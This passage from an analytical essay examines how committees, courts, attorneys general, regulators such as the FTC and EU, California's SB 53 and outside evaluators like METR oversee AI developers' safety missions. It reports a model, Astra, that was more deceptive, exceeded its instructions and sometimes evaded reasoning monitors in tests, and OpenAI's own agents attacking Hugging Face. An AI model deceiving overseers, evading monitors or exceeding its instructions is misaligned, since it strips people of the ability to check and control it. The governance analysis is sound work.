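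The overview also discloses that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, which is a problem because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In tests where researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A safety committee ought to discuss such a finding, especially weeks after OpenAI failed to notice an attack by its own agents, but the overview does not mention the committee. Readers can't tell whether the committee asked for the extra weeks, approved the release without comment or had reservations.

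In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the cancellation but objected that a private company should not make that decision.

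The cancellation is evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts revenue first, but it does not show that the committee works. If managers withdraw a bad model before the committee has to vote on it, a committee that approves everything would have the same record as one that would have refused the model.

### OpenAI's first year, as OpenAI and its critics see it

Critics' main evidence is about staff. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, most recently the Preparedness team, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. When the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Kolter had testified in the spring that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, and that other groups had taken over some of the research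 of two teams dissolved earlier.

An outsider cannot resolve this by counting teams, since a company can reorganize its safety work without reducing it. The critics have a stronger point when they ask who works for the committee itself. The 2025 commitments require the nonprofit to give the committee enough staff and resources, because its members are part-time directors who could not read every test report without help. OpenAI has not publicly identified any such staff.

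The *Report Card* suspected that Paul Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board was a publicity move, while the OpenAI Foundation presented him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The Foundation's announcement also credited the two attorneys general with strengthening OpenAI's governance.

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He votes on the Safety and Security Committee's parent board but only observes the company's board. He has also said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. His criticism suggests that OpenAI did not appoint him only for good publicity.

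Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Because of his appointment to OpenAI's committee, he will now stay out of all the center's model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI, so the government loses some of his time. There are few experienced evaluators, which is one reason it is hard to keep the evaluators, the officials and the companies separate.

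### SB 53

Attorneys general can enforce any law that fits the facts. In California, that now includes a law written for AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

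Such a company must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, for up to $1 million per violation, and the act does not let anyone stop a release.

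The first public test came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also work on its own for long periods. The company had concluded from its tests and its internal advisers' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI also said that it has no definitive way to measure that kind of autonomy and uses proxy measures instead. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

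A judge could more easily decide what the framework required than whether the substitute tests were good enough. A developer that loses can rewrite the requirement and publish its reasons to avoid losing again, because SB 53 requires developers to disclose that they have weakened a commitment but doesn't forbid them from doing so.

Bonta did not cite SB 53 on the first page of his complaint in November, although OpenAI's agents had just carried out the year's most notorious AI attack, on Hugging Face. The act's definitions may be part of the reason. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack may have met none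 of these tests. Bonta could still use a breach of the act later to support his unfair competition claim.

After the attack, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to ask for a stronger SB 53, with shutdown controls and independent audits. The *Report Card* objects that OpenAI's reforms remain voluntary in the meantime. Even if a developer delays adopting a rule it has asked for, the request makes it harder for the developer to argue later that the rule is impossible to follow.

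### The FTC and the European Union

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces America's consumer protection law, formally demanded documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, according to the *Report Card*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

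The FTC asks whether a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, so it approaches Anthropic and OpenAI the same way, regardless of their charters. An FTC inquiry matters more for Anthropic, because it gives public officials a way to see the internal safety records of a company that is not a charity.

The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. It can impose or negotiate an order requiring the company to change, then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order, and the new terms required a privacy committee of independent directors on its board. That committee somewhat resembles OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though Facebook's was created only after a scandal, seven years after the first order.

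The European Union's AI Act has stronger rules for the most capable models. Companies that sell them in Europe must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model directly or with outside experts, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

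OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice that spells out these duties. For each new model, signatories send the Commission a report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. A plaintiff in an American lawsuit might spend a year trying to obtain a document like that.

The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too little time to judge how it will use them. The act also largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running on experimental models, so a company could argue that an incident like this falls outside the act. The code, however, expects signatories to manage risks during development too.

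### Outside evaluators

Evaluators with no legal power have sometimes seen more than officials with subpoenas. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has the most substantial record among them. Anthropic concluded in a report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR responded on 20 October with its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

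METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

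METR's review found that the risk was probably low, but that much of the argument for this conclusion was weak. A court could not easily have produced this finding, because a judge rules for one side or the other. The weak argument matters for a safety mission. If the risk is low only because the models are limited, it will rise as Anthropic improves them, whether or not anybody at the company changes their mind about safety. But METR did not ask whether Anthropic's directors were being faithful to the company's purpose, so its review is not evidence that they were unfaithful.

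Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) five days before the review. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in November, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to look inside models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

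The redaction rights are reasonable, because a report explaining how to break a model's safeguards would do harm, but much depends on who decides what is confidential. An evaluator can protect readers by saying when it has removed something and whether the missing part changes its conclusion. METR did this in effect when it disclosed that the withheld examples had lowered its opinion of the monitoring.

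Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside large banks. METR can publish a criticism, but Anthropic has no legal duty to act on it. Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they often fail to get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

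When outside evaluators' access depends on a company's consent, the employees who provide it can also lose their jobs. Duball writes that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees whom it accused of sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them confirmed having been OpenAI's contact with the evaluators METR and Redwood Research in the review of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Even if they did, other employees will be more careful about what they tell evaluators, including things the evaluators ought to know.

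SB 53 would be little help to outside evaluators. It protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to deal with it, but it doesn't extend that protection to reports made to outside evaluators. An employee who worries about a model is therefore legally safer telling the attorney general, who can sue, than telling METR, even though METR is more likely to understand the problem.

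The evaluators' independence also has small weaknesses. METR says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder now sits on the OpenAI committee that may have to act on METR's findings. A judge deciding how much weight to give a report would want to know both facts, though neither suggests that METR softens its reports, and its review of Anthropic was not lenient.

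The table compares the four kinds of body on the points that matter most for a safety mission.

| | Courts | Attorneys general | Regulators | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start | Somebody with standing, in time | The office itself | The agency itself | The evaluator, if the developer lets it in |
| Access to documents | Broad once a case is under way, and a judge can punish refusal | Subpoenas before a suit, but a judge must enforce them | Formal demands, and in the EU the model itself | As much as the developer agrees to, sometimes a great deal |
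| Technical skill | Low, with hired experts | Low to moderate, with hired experts | Varies | High |
| Question answered | Did this defendant break this duty? | Is there a breach worth pursuing? | Did the company follow rules that bind its competitors too? | How dangerous is the model, and how good is the evidence? |
| Openness | High at trial, low in a settlement | Low until a deal or a suit | Low during an inquiry | Public reports, with redactions |
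| Speed | Years | Months to years | Months to years | Weeks to months |
| Independence | Strong | Elected, and may have to defend an earlier approval | Depends on the government of the day | Depends on the developer's continued consent |

### Remedies

Courts have the strongest remedies but rarely use the most drastic ones. The fullest recent example of an attorney general trying to reform a large nonprofit is New York Attorney General Letitia James's suit against the National Rifle Association (NRA), filed in August 2020 over its leaders' spending. She sought to dissolve the NRA, but a judge rejected that request in 2022. In 2024 a jury found that the former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, owed the NRA millions of dollars. The judge barred him from holding office there for ten years but declined to appoint an outside monitor.

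James removed a leader, which no regulator or evaluator could have done to an AI developer over its mission. But it took four years, and the evidence included spending on private jets and luxury clothes. Directors who had only approved a model too early would be much harder to remove.

Undoing a transaction is harder still once other people have relied on it. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's Tesla pay plan, then worth about $56 billion, because she found that the directors who approved it were not independent enough. The state's Supreme Court restored the plan in December 2025 because cancelling it left Musk unpaid for six years of work. A court trying to reverse OpenAI's restructuring would face the same objection from thousands of investors and employees. Bonta and Jennings could avoid this problem by saying no before the deal closed.

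| Remedy | Courts | Attorneys general | Regulators | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Can order it | Can demand it, with a court's help | Can demand it, and SB 53 and the EU require some of it routinely | Publish what the developer does not redact |
| Stopping a release or practice | Yes, by injunction | Must ask a court | The EU can withdraw a model, the FTC can order a practice to end, and SB 53 has no such power | No |
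| Removing directors | Yes, at a charity, for serious misconduct | Must ask a court | No, though a settlement can change a board's committees | No |
| Undoing a transaction | Possible, but courts are reluctant | Can oppose it beforehand, or ask a court afterwards | Not for abandoning a mission | No |
| Penalties | Can impose them | Must ask a court: up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 | Up to 3% of turnover in the EU, while the FTC mostly needs a broken order | No |

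This table lists almost nothing for evaluators, but their reports can still cost a developer money. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers can read METR's review, and so can an insurer. This commercial pressure is weakest on the risks a safety mission is supposed to cover, because customers care more about a model that leaks their data than about one that might help a stranger make a weapon.

### How one body's work becomes another's evidence

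Suppose directors release a model a week after an outside evaluator reports that its safeguards are inadequate. A stockholder or an attorney general later sues and wants to show the report to the court.

The rule against hearsay is an obstacle if she wants to use the report to prove that the safeguards really were inadequate. Its authors would normally have to testify about their methods, and METR's staff would presumably have to repeat under oath their written doubts about those methods. If she only wants to prove that the directors had been warned, the report is usually admissible without its authors' testimony, because its accuracy doesn't matter for that purpose. An oversight claim needs this kind of proof, and so would a claim under OpenAI's mission-only rule.

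The developer's redactions would not bind the judge either, because a private agreement between a company and an evaluator can't override a subpoena. A plaintiff could seek the full report, the drafts and the developer's requests for changes, and in some cases those requests would be the best evidence. The judge could read trade secrets and dangerous technical details, though she would probably keep them out of public view.

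Officials can also get evidence from private lawsuits. Although Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, the documents that the company had to produce exposed Altman's stakes in companies that do business with it. A committee of the House of Representatives opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees share sales, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public, according to the *Report Card*.

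Courts and regulators can also order an outside evaluation where a developer has none. The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to have an independent assessor review its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the controls effective for a period that ended in early 2017, although Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. The usefulness of a required audit depends on what the order says about who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see.

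Tying outside evaluations too closely to enforcement could make developers less open with evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in voluntarily, and a candid report is useful to them partly because they can fix the problem before anyone sues. If plaintiffs regularly used such reports as evidence, a developer's lawyers would advise it to narrow the scope of the next agreement, or to ask for criticism by phone instead of in writing. A law that required audits and fixed what auditors may see, which is roughly what OpenAI asked Newsom for, would take that choice away from the developer.
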